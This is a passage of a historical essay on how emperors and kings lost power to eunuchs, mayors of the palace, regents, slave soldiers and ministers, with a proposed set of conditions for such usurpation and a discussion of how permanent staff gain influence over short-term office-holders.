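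An emperor's order against a eunuch worked partly because other people were ready to carry it out. Eunuchs such as Liu had rivals in the palace who wanted their jobs. Military power was also divided. Eunuchs commanded some of the palace guard, but the guard directorate was separate from the one that endorsed memorials, and its tallies had to match the Ministry of War's before troops could move. No Ming eunuch had an army like the one that had protected the Tang eunuchs from Emperor Wenzong.

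A eunuch's family came closest to taking the throne in 1461. Cao Jixiang had helped restore the Zhengtong emperor in a coup four years earlier, and he had troops loyal to him in the capital. His adopted son, Cao Qin, planned to storm the palace while Cao Jixiang brought over the soldiers inside. Two generals heard of the plot and pushed a written warning through a gap in a palace gate. The emperor kept the gates shut and had Cao Jixiang arrested. Cao Qin attacked anyway, failed to get in, and killed himself within a day.

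Officials' obedience mattered as much to Wei Zhongxian's power as soldiers did. When police came to Suzhou in 1626 to arrest a Donglin official, a crowd rioted in his defence. Dardess observes that the persecuted Donglin officials could have joined such resistance but gave themselves up, because they never questioned the emperor's right to the final decision. Their obedience allowed Wei to kill them with orders in the emperor's name. When a new emperor issued an order against Wei, Wei's allies obeyed it just as readily.

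The Tianqi emperor probably had the same power to destroy Wei throughout his reign, but to use it he would have needed to hear the case against Wei from someone Wei did not control, and to care about it.

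## Mayors of the palace: ministers with lands and followers of their own

A Ming eunuch who lost the emperor's favour had little to fall back on. The mayors of the palace, who displaced the Merovingian kings of the Franks, had estates, armed followers and relatives in high office. A king could sometimes kill a mayor, but he then had to deal with the mayor's family.

The Franks ruled most of what is now France and Belgium and part of western Germany. They often divided this territory among several kings, and by the seventh century it had three main parts: Neustria in the north-west, Austrasia in the north-east and Burgundy in the south-east. Each could have its own palace, meaning the king's household rather than a building, and its own mayor.

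### How a household manager came to command armies

The mayor at first managed the royal household's servants, supplies and estates. Kings rewarded service mainly with land and offices, so anyone who wanted either came to the palace, where the mayor could help or obstruct him. The household also included armed men, and a mayor who fed and housed them might come to lead them.

Much of what we know about the early mayors comes from a seventh-century chronicler known as Fredegar, whom Wallace-Hadrill (1960) translated in *The Fourth Book of the Chronicle of Fredegar with its continuations*. In 613 Chlothar II of Neustria took over the other two Frankish kingdoms after Warnachar, the mayor in Burgundy, deserted to his side. Chlothar swore to keep Warnachar in office for life, and so gave up the power to dismiss him, a king's simplest remedy against a minister.

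In about 617 the Lombards of Italy asked Chlothar to cancel their yearly tribute of 12,000 gold coins. They offered him 36,000 at once, equal to three years' tribute, and secretly gave Warnachar and the other two mayors 1,000 each, a quarter of one year's tribute in total. On the mayors' advice, Chlothar accepted the offer and gave up a permanent income.

Even so, a strong adult king could do without a mayor. When Warnachar died in about 626, his son married Warnachar's widow, and Chlothar, furious, had the son killed. Chlothar then asked the Burgundian nobles whether they wanted a new mayor. According to Fredegar, they unanimously refused and begged to deal with the king directly, presumably because they thought a mayor would keep some of the king's favours for himself.

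Child kings gave the mayors a better opportunity. Chlothar's son Dagobert I died in 638 or 639, leaving Austrasia to one young son, Sigebert III, and Neustria and Burgundy to an even younger one, Clovis II. Sigebert was about eleven when he led an army against a rebel duke in Thuringia. Some of his commanders wanted to fight that day and others the next, and a few were in touch with the enemy. His army lost, and he sat on his horse and wept. Grimoald, one of the two dukes who guarded him during the battle, was the son of Pippin I, who had been mayor of Austrasia. A few years later Grimoald got another duke to kill his main rival, and became mayor himself.

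Around 642 the queen mother revived the office in Burgundy for a Frank named Flaochad. She won over the bishops and dukes one by one, and he promised them, by letter and on oath, to protect their ranks and dignities. Nobles who chose a mayor could bargain with him in this way, and they then had less reason to let a king dismiss him, because they would lose what he had promised. They had more reason to keep him if their kingdom was separate, since with a palace nearby they could hope for offices that might otherwise go to strangers.

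Some of a mayor's property came with the job. Fouracre, in *Comparing the resources of the Merovingian and Carolingian states*, cites a charter of 690 about an estate that three successive mayors had held before it returned to the king. Land of that kind did not make an office hereditary. But Grimoald's family also had its own estates around the river Meuse, and it could use the king's grants to strengthen its position there. In the 640s Grimoald built two monasteries, Stavelot and Malmedy, on land from Sigebert's forest in the Ardennes. Gerberding (1982), in *A Critical Study of The Liber Historiae Francorum*, stresses that these were royal foundations and that Grimoald acted as the king's agent. Still, they stood in a district where his family was powerful, and the family later treated them as allies.

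### Grimoald's son on the throne

When Sigebert III died in the 650s, or perhaps a little earlier, he left a young son, also called Dagobert. Merovingian kings wore their hair long, and Grimoald had the boy's head shaved, which marked him as unfit to rule. The bishop of Poitiers took the boy to Ireland, and Grimoald made his own son king. The Neustrians later captured Grimoald and handed him over to Clovis II, who had him executed.

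This is the version in the *Liber Historiae Francorum*, a Neustrian chronicle of about 727. Wallace-Hadrill dates the usurpation to 660–662, when Clovis was already dead. Gerberding defends the chronicle, partly by redating the death of Abbess Geretrud of Nivelles. Grimoald's daughter succeeded her without any trouble, so Grimoald was probably still in power when Geretrud died. An earlier editor had placed her death in 659, but Gerberding recalculates it as 17 March 657, when Clovis was still alive.

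Grimoald's attempt lasted longer than the story suggests. A surviving charter is dated to the sixth year of a King Childebert who can only be Grimoald's son, so the son must have reigned for at least five years. Childebert was a traditional Merovingian name, and later king lists describe him as "adopted", so Grimoald had evidently passed his son off as the heir of the king he had served. Even while removing the rightful heir, Grimoald did not claim that his own family had any right to rule.

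The disguise had two weaknesses. Clovis II, a real Merovingian with an army, ruled the neighbouring kingdom and had a claim to his brother's throne, and the exiled boy was still alive. Some twenty years later the boy's friends heard from travellers that he had grown up in good health, and they asked the English bishop Wilfrid to send him home. He reigned in Austrasia as Dagobert II until his murder in 679.

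### Fighting for possession of the king

Later mayors kept the Merovingians as kings and fought over who would control them. In 673 Ebroin, the mayor of Neustria, put Theuderic III on the throne without summoning the nobles. According to a contemporary life of Bishop Leudegar, one of Ebroin's enemies, the nobles feared that Ebroin would keep the king for his name and use it to harm anyone he chose. They brought in Theuderic's brother, Childeric II, as king and sent Theuderic and Ebroin to monasteries.

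Childeric II had a will of his own. In 675 he was murdered by a nobleman he had ordered flogged. Ebroin then left his monastery and gathered support for a boy he presented as a lost Merovingian prince. He no longer needed the boy once he had regained control of Theuderic.

In 687 Pippin II, the son of Grimoald's sister, led the Austrasians to victory over Theuderic and the Neustrian mayor at Tertry, in northern France. He took charge of the king and left him on the throne. Gerberding argues that Pippin's family gained control of Neustria slowly, through marriages and alliances with local factions, rather than through the battle alone. Earlier Neustrian leaders had gained power in much the same way.

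In 714 Pippin's son Grimoald, the mayor of Neustria, was praying in a church when a man named Rantgar killed him. An annal translated in *Rise of the Carolingians* records that Pippin gave the office to Grimoald's son Theudoald, a little boy. Mayors had gained power because kings were children, but this mayor was also a child, and when Pippin died the same year, his widow, Plectrude, tried to govern on her grandson's behalf.

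The Neustrians drove Theudoald out and chose a mayor of their own. After the king died, they fetched a Merovingian from a monastery, let his hair grow and made him King Chilperic II. Charles Martel, Pippin's son by another woman, fought them and set up a rival Merovingian, Chlothar IV. Chlothar died in about 718. Charles had won the war by then, and he soon got hold of Chilperic and accepted him as king. Each side already had an army and a mayor, but each still found a Merovingian to be king.

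### A throne left empty

After Theuderic IV died in 737, Charles Martel left the throne vacant and governed until his own death in 741. During those years, scribes dated documents by the number of years since Theuderic had died.

Charles could do this partly because so many armed men owed their living to him. He led successful campaigns almost every year, which brought in plunder to share. He and his sons also rewarded warriors with land that belonged to the Church. A church council of 743 justified this as a necessity of war and required the warriors to pay the churches a token rent. Fouracre cautions that kings and nobles had only recently given the Church much of this land, so the state's long-term gain is hard to measure. But the warriors had received their land from the mayor, so they had reason to follow him whether or not there was a king.

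Charles's sons, Carloman and Pippin III, divided the government between them and soon faced revolts. Their half-brother Grifo wanted a share, and the duke of Bavaria, their brother-in-law, fought them. A ninth-century chronicler recalled that outlying dukes had long refused to obey the mayors because, they said, they could no longer serve the Merovingian kings as they used to. In early 743 the brothers removed this excuse by enthroning Childeric III, whose exact parentage is uncertain. The timing suggests that the revolts prompted the decision, though no source from the period explains it. In a charter of the following year, Childeric called Carloman the man who had placed him on the throne.

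### The change of dynasty in 751

Carloman retired to a monastery in 747, which left Pippin the only mayor. In the usual story, Pippin sent a bishop and a chaplain to Rome to ask Pope Zachary about kings who had no royal power. The pope answered that "it was better to call him king who actually possessed royal power". The Franks then made Pippin king, and a bishop anointed him with holy oil. Childeric's hair was cut off and he was sent to a monastery.

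Costambeys, Innes and MacLean (2014), in *The creation of Carolingian kingship to 800*, consider almost everything about Pippin's accession uncertain. Charters, the best evidence, show that he was still mayor on 20 June 751 and was king by 1 March 752. The Frankish narratives probably date from after 768, when his sons had succeeded him and needed his accession to look proper. Roman sources from the time don't cover it, since the official biography of Pope Zachary stops at 749 and the surviving collection of letters between the popes and Pippin's family has none from between 747 and 753. Costambeys and colleagues therefore doubt that the pope approved the accession beforehand.

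Later writers used the episode for their own purposes, as McKitterick notes in *The Illusion of Royal Power in the Carolingian Annals* (2000). Pope Gregory VII, who in the eleventh century claimed the power to depose a German king, wanted Zachary to have deposed Childeric, while François Hotman, a sixteenth-century French Protestant lawyer, wanted it to have been the Frankish people.

We can be more confident about what came next. In 754 Zachary's successor, Stephen II, crossed the Alps to ask for help against the Lombards, and he anointed Pippin again, together with his two sons. Einhard names Stephen as the pope who ordered Childeric's deposition. That can't be right if Pippin was king by March 752, because Stephen became pope only later that month.

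### Were the last Merovingians idle?

Einhard made the last Merovingians look poor as well as powerless. In his account, the king owned one small estate with a few servants, otherwise lived on whatever the mayor chose to give him, and travelled to the yearly assembly in an ox cart driven by a ploughman. Einhard wrote this in about 817, more than sixty years after the last Merovingian reign. He was open about his personal tie to the new dynasty, saying that Charlemagne, Pippin's son, had looked after him as a child and that it would be ungrateful not to record Charlemagne's deeds.

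Some of his details may not have been signs of poverty. The ox cart could have been part of an old royal ceremony. Fouracre points out that other sources name the single estate as Montmacq, which was a public palace. He suggests that the other royal estates still existed but the mayors controlled them.

Documents from before Charles Martel's time give a different impression of the kings. *'Placita' and the settlement of disputes in later Merovingian Francia* (1986) counts 87 Frankish documents of the seventh and early eighth centuries in the standard edition, of which 24 record disputes settled before the king. Nearly all of the disputes were about land, and more than two-thirds of the records survive in the original. In 697 the court of Childebert III ruled against one of Pippin II's sons in a quarrel with a monastery over an estate. In about 710 it ruled against another son, the mayor Grimoald,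 over the tolls from a fair. A charter of 694 mentions that a man was fined 600 gold coins for failing to join a royal campaign.

The judgments show at least that the mayor's family had to argue its case in the king's court and sometimes lost. A puppet king would probably not have ruled against his master's sons, but a record in the king's name does not prove that he made the decision himself. Nobles sat with him, and Pippin may have accepted the loss of a few estates so that people would respect the court.

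Gerberding finds no hostility between strong mayors and weak kings in the *Liber Historiae Francorum*. The nobles of Neustria wanted a legitimate Merovingian they could all serve and a capable mayor to keep the peace among them. King and mayor depended on each other. Palmer (2024) argues in *The Rise of the Shadow Kings (613–751)* that the end of the dynasty may not have seemed inevitable, or even desirable, until Charles Martel's wars of the 730s.

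The critics have not entirely disproved Einhard. Fouracre finds few signs that the late Merovingians managed their rights and income energetically, and cautiously agrees with Einhard on that point. Einhard's description also fits Childeric III fairly well. Childeric could not dismiss the mayors who had enthroned him, and no one is known to have fought for him when Pippin deposed him. Einhard, mistakenly or deliberately, extended this picture back over several generations of kings. If the judgments mean what they appear to mean, the lasting transfer of authority came after about 719, when Charles Martel had beaten his rivals, and the usurpation took decades rather than a century.

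### Why keep a powerless king?

Grimoald and Pippin III each replaced a Merovingian with a member of his own family, about a century apart. Grimoald lost his life, while Pippin's descendants went on to rule most of western Europe.

In Grimoald's time many people who owed the mayor nothing would still obey a Merovingian. A mayor who governed in the king's name could use that obedience without earning it from each duke and bishop. If he took the title himself, he had to give them another reason to obey, and rival nobles could ask why they should not be king instead. While a Merovingian sat on the throne, those nobles could compete to be mayor without disputing who was king. An idle king was also useful to the mayor because he occupied a position that a more dangerous person might have wanted.

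Keeping a king was risky, because other nobles could capture him, as they did Theuderic III in 673, or he could try to rule for himself, as Childeric II did. A mayor therefore had reason to remove the dynasty once he could secure obedience without it. Pippin III could do so because the Church's anointing gave him a sacred character that did not depend on Merovingian blood, his family had commanded Frankish armies for generations, and the nobles had had decades to get used to its leadership. Grimoald had only his son's false adoption into the royal family to rely on.

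Besides legitimacy, Pippin had two advantages that Grimoald lacked. Grimoald had a Merovingian king on his border, whereas in 751 nobody else had both a Merovingian and an army to support him. Pippin was also the sole mayor of a united kingdom. He might have succeeded even without the Church. If the pope did not approve beforehand, Pippin may have taken the throne first and found some of his justifications later. Frankish writers' efforts to supply him with a papal answer show that they thought a change of dynasty needed one, at least afterwards.

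Charles Martel's years without a king are harder to explain this way. They suggest that a sufficiently successful general could rule for a while with no king on the throne. His sons, who did not yet have victories like his, installed a king within two years of his death.

### Japan, where nobody took the throne

Japanese ministers and generals faced the same choice many times, and none of them founded a new imperial dynasty. The same family has held the throne throughout Japan's reliably recorded history, though others governed for most of that time.

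| Period | Nominal rulers | Who usually governed |
|---|---|---|
| 858 to 1068 | Emperors | Regents from the Fujiwara family |
| 1086 to about 1160 | Emperors | Retired emperors |
| 1203 to 1333 | Emperors and shoguns | Regents from the Hōjō family |
| 1603 to 1868 | Emperors | Shoguns from the Tokugawa family |

A shogun was a military ruler formally commissioned by the emperor. Under the Hōjō there were two nominal rulers, since the regent governed for a shogun who was supposed to govern for an emperor. Later heads of the Hōjō family sometimes resigned as regent but kept control. By the 1320s people said that a steward of the household made many of the decisions.

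The Fujiwara had little to gain from taking the throne because they married their daughters to emperors. Their grandsons became emperors and usually grew up among their Fujiwara relatives. Fujiwara no Michinaga, who dominated the court in the early eleventh century, was the grandfather of three emperors.

The Hōjō were provincial warriors of modest birth, and other warriors would probably not have accepted one of them as shogun. When the first line of shoguns died out in 1219, the Hōjō sent to Kyoto, the imperial capital, for an infant from a noble family, and from 1252 they used imperial princes. These shoguns tended to become inconvenient as they grew up and gained allies. Between 1244 and 1308 the Hōjō removed five in a row and replaced each with a younger one.

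The Hōjō treated emperors similarly. In 1221 the retired emperor Go-Toba called on the country's warriors to overthrow them. The Hōjō took Kyoto within about a month, exiled him and two other retired emperors, and replaced the reigning emperor, a small child, with another member of the imperial family. The family was large enough to provide a replacement whenever the Hōjō needed one, so they could remove an emperor without ending the dynasty.

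Pippin's supporters could cite a reply from Rome in his favour, but an outsider who wanted the Japanese throne would also have struggled to find anyone who could declare him entitled to it. The emperors claimed descent from the sun goddess, and no conquest or election could give another family that ancestry. In 769 supporters of Dōkyō, a Buddhist monk and the favourite of the reigning empress, reported an oracle that he should become emperor. She sent an official to the shrine to check, and he brought back the answer that the throne must always go to a member of the imperial line. When the empress died the following year, the court banished Dōkyō.

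The Japanese emperor's duties may also have protected him. A Frankish king was supposed to lead armies and distribute land, and by 751 the mayor had been doing both for so long that he seemed to lack only the title. The emperor performed religious rites, granted court ranks and appointed the shogun. A shogun who abolished the throne would have destroyed the source of his commission, and rival warlords could have claimed that they owed him nothing.

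Under this arrangement the dynasty was safer than the people who governed for it. In 1333 Emperor Go-Daigo found generals willing to fight the Hōjō in his name, including Ashikaga Takauji, whom the Hōjō had sent to defeat him. The last regent and hundreds of his followers killed themselves. Three years later Takauji drove Go-Daigo out of Kyoto and installed an emperor from another branch of the family, who made him shogun in 1338. In 1868 opponents of the Tokugawa overthrew them in the name of a fifteen-year-old emperor and then governed for him themselves, much as ministers were coming to govern for kings in parts of Europe.

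## How far the historical cases support a general rule

Rulers lost power to bodyguards, secretaries and landed ministers in such different ways that any rule covering them all has to be fairly abstract. One candidate is that intermediaries take over when four conditions hold together:

1. The ruler has no second channel, so he can neither learn what is happening nor get an order carried out except through these intermediaries.
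2. He cannot judge their work.
3. He cannot replace them at a cost he is willing to bear.
4. They can act together, either as an organised group or under one leader.

The table applies these conditions to five courts in the periods when their intermediaries were strongest. The possible outcomes, from mildest to most extreme, are influencing the ruler, governing in the ruler's name, choosing the ruler and replacing the dynasty.

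| Court | No second channel | Cannot judge their work | Cannot replace them | They can act together | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome: the Guard, 41–193 | Rarely | No | Partly | Yes | Choice of ruler |
| Later Han: eunuchs, 125–189 | Partly | Under child emperors | Partly | Yes | Choice of ruler once, later rule in a boy's name |
| Tang: eunuchs, 820–900 | Partly | No | Yes | Mostly | Choice of ruler and rule in his name |
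| Ming: eunuchs, 1435–1627 | Often | Often | No | Rarely | Rule in the ruler's name |
| Francia: mayors, 719–751 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Replacement of the dynasty |

No court in the table clearly meets all four conditions, even though these cases suggested the rule. Emperor Wenzong of the Tang knew what his eunuchs were doing and had officials to plot with, but he could not get rid of them. Some Ming emperors saw almost nobody except eunuchs, yet an emperor could destroy even the most powerful eunuch overnight. A ruler's ignorance seems to help intermediaries decide things in his name, but it doesn't protect them once he turns against them.

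The ruler's inability to replace his servants fits the more extreme outcomes much better, but it is nearly circular as an explanation, because a ruler who cannot dismiss his minister has already lost much of the power whose loss we are trying to explain. The condition is useful as a warning only if it refers to facts that people could observe earlier, such as who commands the nearest troops, who owns land, and whether the ruler has sworn to keep a minister for life. By those standards, the Tang eunuchs and the Frankish mayors looked dangerous well before their greatest successes.

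The conditions also leave out everyone outside the palace. In Rome, Later Han and Tang, generals from the frontiers or provinces eventually decided who would rule. The scores also depend on judgement, and it is easier to judge confidently when the outcome is known.

### The selection problem

In all five courts, intermediaries went beyond influencing the ruler and gained power themselves. That is because people remember these courts for such intermediaries, while the far more numerous guards, secretaries and ministers who did their jobs and retired left few stories behind.

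Studying only the courts where intermediaries took over can mislead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 300 courts out of 1,000 meet the four conditions, and that intermediaries take over in 30 of those and in seven of the other 700. Meeting the conditions then raises the risk of usurpation from one per cent to ten, but nine in ten of the courts that meet them still escape it. A historian who studies only the 37 usurpations will find the conditions in 81 per cent of them and may conclude that courts that meet the conditions are doomed. Calculating the actual risk requires also counting the courts where no usurpation happened.

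Historians have no such count for usurpation, but they have one for the violent deaths of rulers. Chen and Lin (2026), in *A Quantitative History of Regicide in China*, studied 1,948 rulers of 448 Chinese states between 1046 BC and 1911. They found that 35.7 per cent died unnaturally, or about 2.9 for every 100 years of rule. Peasant uprisings caused only 1.4 per cent of these deaths. Relatives, trusted ministers and invading armies caused the rest, and members of the court were far more dangerous than the masses. The risk was higher for rulers who took the throne under a regency of ministers, and lower for those who had appointed a successor.

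European kings were safer than Chinese rulers. In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) cite the criminologist Manuel Eisner's estimates that 1.1 rulers were murdered per 100 years of rule in the eleventh century and 0.19 in the eighteenth. The Chinese figure includes forced suicides, so it is not strictly comparable.

These counts at least include rulers who died naturally, but how a ruler died is a poor measure of whether his power was usurped. A minister with a useful puppet has good reason to keep him alive. Emperor Xian of Han, who never governed, abdicated and died of natural causes fourteen years later.

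Some rulers also killed potential usurpers before they could act. *Determinants of political purges in autocracies* (2020) finds that founding emperors in China purged more people towards the end of their lives, which suggests they feared for their heirs. If a purge worked, the victim appears in the records as a loyal general whom a suspicious emperor murdered, and nobody can tell which of these generals would have rebelled.

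### Rulers who kept their servants in check

Cardinal Mazarin, chief minister of France, died on 9 March 1661. The next day Louis XIV, who was 22, told his ministers that he would govern by himself. He forbade them to sign anything, even a passport, without his command. He kept his mother, his brother and the great nobles out of his inner council and filled it with three men who owed their careers to royal service. Many courtiers expected him to get bored, but he governed without a chief minister until he died in 1715.

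Nicolas Fouquet, who ran the royal finances, had been the most likely successor to Mazarin. He was rich, had many clients and was fortifying an island off Brittany. According to a well-known story, he gave Louis false accounts in the afternoons, and in the evenings his rival Jean-Baptiste Colbert showed the king where the figures were wrong. Fouquet also held a legal office that entitled him to a trial before the high court of Paris, where he had friends. He was persuaded to sell the office, and in September 1661 Louis had him arrested. The judges eventually sentenced him to banishment, which Louis changed to life imprisonment. Louis then relied for decades on two rival families, Colbert's and the Le Telliers.

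Louis had a second channel and an expert to check the accounts, he lowered the cost of dismissing Fouquet before he acted, and his later ministers were unlikely to combine against him, all of which fits the proposed rule. Mazarin's case fits less well. Louis became king at four, and for most of his childhood he could neither check Mazarin's work nor realistically replace him. Mazarin made an enormous fortune, but he also trained the boy to govern, and power passed to Louis without a struggle. None of the four conditions covers what an intermediary wants. Mazarin's position may have encouraged his loyalty, since he was an Italian whom much of the French nobility hated, and rebels had twice driven him out of the country.

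The Ottoman sultans gave their chief ministers, the grand viziers, more formal power than Louis gave anyone. A grand vizier kept the sultan's seal, presided over the council and often led the army. Ibrahim Pasha, who had come to the palace as a slave and become a close friend of Suleiman the Magnificent, held the post for thirteen years. Suleiman had him strangled in March 1536 and took his property.

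Kara Mustafa seemed harder to remove. He had grown up in the household of the Köprülüs, a family that had controlled the grand vizierate since 1656, when the first Köprülü to hold the office demanded a free hand over appointments. The sultan's executioners reached him at Belgrade in December 1683, three months after he failed to capture Vienna. He had his army with him, but he handed over the seal and let them strangle him.

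The sultans had much more trouble with their infantry, the janissaries. In 1622 Osman II was reported to be planning a new army to replace them. The janissaries deposed him, and he was murdered soon afterwards. Sultans could kill the man who ran their government, but they could not safely dismiss these soldiers, who had no role in running it. Mahmud II destroyed the janissaries in 1826, after building up other troops.

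### Slave soldiers and the length of reigns

The janissaries had begun as slaves, and rulers had used slave soldiers for centuries before them. Caliph al-Mu'tasim (reigned 833–842) built an army of Turks from Central Asia, many of them bought as slaves. Like eunuchs, they appealed to rulers because they were foreigners with no local allies. In 861 Turkish soldiers murdered al-Mu'tasim's son, Caliph al-Mutawakkil, and by 870 they had overthrown at least three of the next four caliphs.

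Egypt's slave soldiers, called *mamluks*, went further and took the throne themselves. In 1250 they killed the sultan Turanshah, whose late father had bought many of them and who had begun to promote his own followers over them. They soon made one of their own officers sultan, and mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517. As with the Guard that Severus recruited, the soldiers' gratitude to one ruler did little to protect his successor.

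Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, offer evidence that such armies made rulers less secure in general. They compared how long monarchs reigned in western Europe and in the Islamic world before 1500. Reigns were similar in length in the eighth century. After that, Christian kings increasingly outlasted sultans, partly because fewer were overthrown. *Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy* dates the split to some time in the tenth century and calls it a simple and powerful finding.

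Blaydes and Chaney explain the gap by how rulers raised troops. Charlemagne could not collect enough tax to pay an army, so he required landholders to supply soldiers. Kings came to depend on barons who had their own land and men. The barons could bargain with the king, which limited his power but gave them less reason to overthrow him. A sultan with mamluks did not need the local landowners, so they had little bargaining power, and he had no settled arrangement with anyone who could restrain him or help him against his own soldiers.

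The gap persisted long after 1500. According to *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit*, the chance that a European ruler would be deposed stayed at around 30 per cent until the nineteenth century, while for Islamic rulers it reached almost 60 per cent in the eighteenth. It is harder to show that slave soldiers caused the gap, because the two regions differed in many other ways.

One difference was how they chose a new ruler. Kokkonen and Sundell studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 and found that fewer were deposed where the eldest son inherited. A son can usually wait for his father to die, while a brother close to the king's age may not outlive him. Courtiers who know who the next king will be also have less reason to desert an ageing one. In *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, Kokkonen and Sundell suggest the difference in succession as another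 explanation for the gap. The Church allowed a king only one wife, which limited the number of rival heirs, but Islamic rulers could have sons by many women and generally did not reserve the throne for the eldest.

China is a problem for the theory because its emperors became more secure without having to bargain with barons or a parliament. Huang and Yang, in *A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism*, find that reigns lengthened and depositions fell sharply between the seventh and tenth centuries, mainly because elites fought each other less. They credit the civil service examinations, which filled the government with men who had no inherited power. In their data on 12,752 Ming candidates, family background made little difference to results at the first two levels, and wealth counted against candidates at the highest level.

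Like mamluks, examination graduates owed their positions to the ruler, but they were not soldiers. Servants without an independent power base may therefore be fairly safe for a ruler if they are also unarmed. However, the long-run trend included some bad periods for rulers. The Fairbank Center's *How an Emperor Can Lose His Power* notes that the elite deposed five of the twelve late Tang emperors.

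*Storm from the Steppes* (Smith, 2025) combines the military and hereditary explanations, using data on more than 300 dynasties across Europe and Asia between 1000 and 1799. Rulers in dynasties where a single son normally inherited lasted just over 15 years on average, and other rulers about six. Smith scores each dynasty 0, 1 or 2 for its reliance on Inner Asian cavalry, a category that includes many mamluk armies. Each extra point was associated with a drop of about 30 percentage points in the likelihood of father-to-son succession. Such armies followed proven commanders and changed sides easily, so a dynasty that depended on them could not risk an inexperienced heir.

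Rulers with these armies lasted about as long as other rulers who lacked father-to-son succession. If the soldiers themselves had added to the danger, we would expect shorter reigns. Smith also points out that father-to-son succession lasted under both feudal armies in Europe and bureaucratic ones in China, and doubts that the contrast Blaydes and Chaney drew mattered as much as reliance on the cavalry. But the cavalry may have shortened reigns indirectly, by discouraging a safer rule of succession. In that case, Blaydes and Chaney would be partly right that armies affected how long rulers lasted, but wrong about how.

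Many historians also reject the word "feudalism" because scholars have applied it to societies with almost nothing in common. *Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy* defends the term but corrects some of Blaydes and Chaney's history. They connect the barons' rise partly with heavy cavalry charges in Charlemagne's time, whereas the paper dates that style of fighting to the late eleventh or early twelfth century. If that dating is right, the charges came too late to have started a divergence in the tenth.

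The biggest weakness of these studies as evidence about usurpation is that they measure length of reign, and a monarch can reign for a long time without ruling. Emperor Xian kept his title for 31 years, about twice the average Smith found for dynasties with father-to-son succession, because a series of warlords found him useful.

The argument about barons also seems to conflict with the case of Francia, where a minister with his own land and followers displaced the king. The number of such people probably matters. Many barons of similar strength could restrain a king and also stop one another from replacing him, but by 751 Pippin had no rival of similar strength left.

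### Ministers who took a king's power for good

Blaydes and Chaney think their argument may explain why the Glorious Revolution of 1688 happened in England and not in Egypt. Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and declared that the crown could not raise taxes, or keep an army in peacetime, without its consent. Over the next century and a half, ministers took over the government. Queen Anne was the last monarch to veto a bill, in 1708, and William IV was the last to dismiss a government, in 1834. That government had a majority in the House of Commons. The new prime minister could not win a majority, and within five months the king had to take the old ministers back.

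The rise of the British cabinet was a lasting transfer of real authority from the monarch to ministers, and several kings fought it. The monarch kept the throne, and bills still need royal assent. The transfer had most features of usurpation, yet hardly anyone today thinks of cabinet ministers as usurpers.

A Tang eunuch who declared the emperor temporarily unable to reign would have been staging a coup, but Belgian ministers did this to their king in 1990 with his agreement. At the end of March, King Baudouin told the prime minister that his conscience would not let him sign a law permitting abortion. In early April the ministers declared him unable to reign and signed the law themselves, and parliament restored him to his functions the next day.

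The four conditions do not separate good cases from bad ones either, since Britain would be close to the Tang in the table. British kings had plenty of other informants and could often judge their ministers' work. They lost power because they could not replace ministers who had the support of the Commons, which voted the taxes, and because ministers learned to resign together.

The cases differ because British ministers became accountable to someone else. A vote in the Commons or a general election could remove them from the power they had taken from the king. Nobody could dismiss the late Tang eunuchs peacefully, and it took a provincial army to end their power.

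Being accountable to someone does not by itself make an intermediary's power legitimate. The mayor Flaochad made promises to the bishops and dukes of Burgundy in return for their support, and few people would call that constitutional government. Before 1832 only a small minority of British men could vote, so ministers answered mainly to landowners. It may have made little difference to a farm labourer in 1750 whether a king or a duke's friends governed him. The case that ministers had legitimately taken over the king's power became much stronger as the vote spread to nearly all adults.

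A king who had hired ministers expecting obedience could still fairly say that they had taken his power. Most people approve because they think the voters have a better claim to it than he did. Ministers could therefore now usurp the voters' power, for example by controlling the news or refusing to hold elections, without changing the king's position.

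## Rotating office-holders and permanent staff

An election can remove a whole government, but most of the officials who worked for it keep their jobs. Officials who stay in post while the office-holders above them change are called *permanent staff*. Many governments have also used *rotation*, replacing office-holders after a fixed, usually short, term. The usual aim is to stop anyone from holding power long enough to become hard to remove. Critics object that rotation simply moves power to the staff.

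Some argue that an office-holder who serves a short term has little time to learn the job and so has to rely on people who know it. These are usually the staff, who have been there longest. Shorter terms therefore leave more of the real decisions to the staff. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this amounts to a series of poorly informed principals, while the agent stays as well informed as before.

Suppose a new office-holder needs a year and a half to learn how to check the staff's work, and then checks it properly until the term ends.

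| Length of term | Years left for real supervision | Share of the term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 | 0% |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 25% |
| 4 years | 2.5 | 63% |
| 8 years | 6.5 | 81% |

The year and a half is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If learning took six years, even an eight-year term would leave only 25 per cent for supervision. The calculation also assumes that office-holders who know how to check the staff will do so. As with any agent, weak supervision of the staff matters only if their aims differ from their superiors'.

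### Cato and the treasury clerks

Quaestors, junior magistrates who served for one year near the start of their political careers, were in charge of the Roman Republic's treasury. According to Plutarch's *Life of Cato the Younger*, written more than a century and a half after the events, the clerks knew the accounts and the relevant laws thoroughly, while the quaestors were young and ignorant and needed the clerks to teach them. The clerks would not give up any power to them and "were superiors themselves".

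Cato, who became quaestor in 65 BC, had refused to stand for the office until he had read the laws about it and questioned people with experience of it. Once in office, he expelled the chief clerk from the treasury for a breach of trust involving an inheritance and had another clerk tried for fraud. The clerks fought back by courting the other quaestors.

Catulus, a censor with a great reputation for justice, defended the clerk accused of fraud. After losing the argument, he begged for an acquittal anyway. The votes went against the clerk by one, so Catulus sent for Marcus Lollius, another quaestor, who had missed the trial because he was ill. Lollius arrived in a litter and cast the vote that saved the clerk. Cato ignored the verdict and refused to employ or pay him.

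Yakobson and Horstkotte (1997), in *“Yes, Quaestor.” A Republican Politician Versus the Power of the Clerks*, compare this to a suspension for the length of Cato's term. They think these humble clerks closely resembled modern senior civil servants in being experienced, confident and hard to dismiss. A clerk who disliked Cato could wait for his year in office to end, because clerks kept their posts when politicians left.

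They also warn against relying too heavily on the story. It is the only account of its kind about the treasury, and Plutarch tells it to illustrate Cato's character. A historian like Livy would hardly have described a quarrel between a quaestor and his clerks. The story offers limited support for the claim that ignorant quaestors depended on their staff, but it also counts against the idea that a short term makes control impossible. Within his year, Cato made the treasury's debtors pay, paid its creditors promptly and improved the registration of decrees to prevent forgeries.

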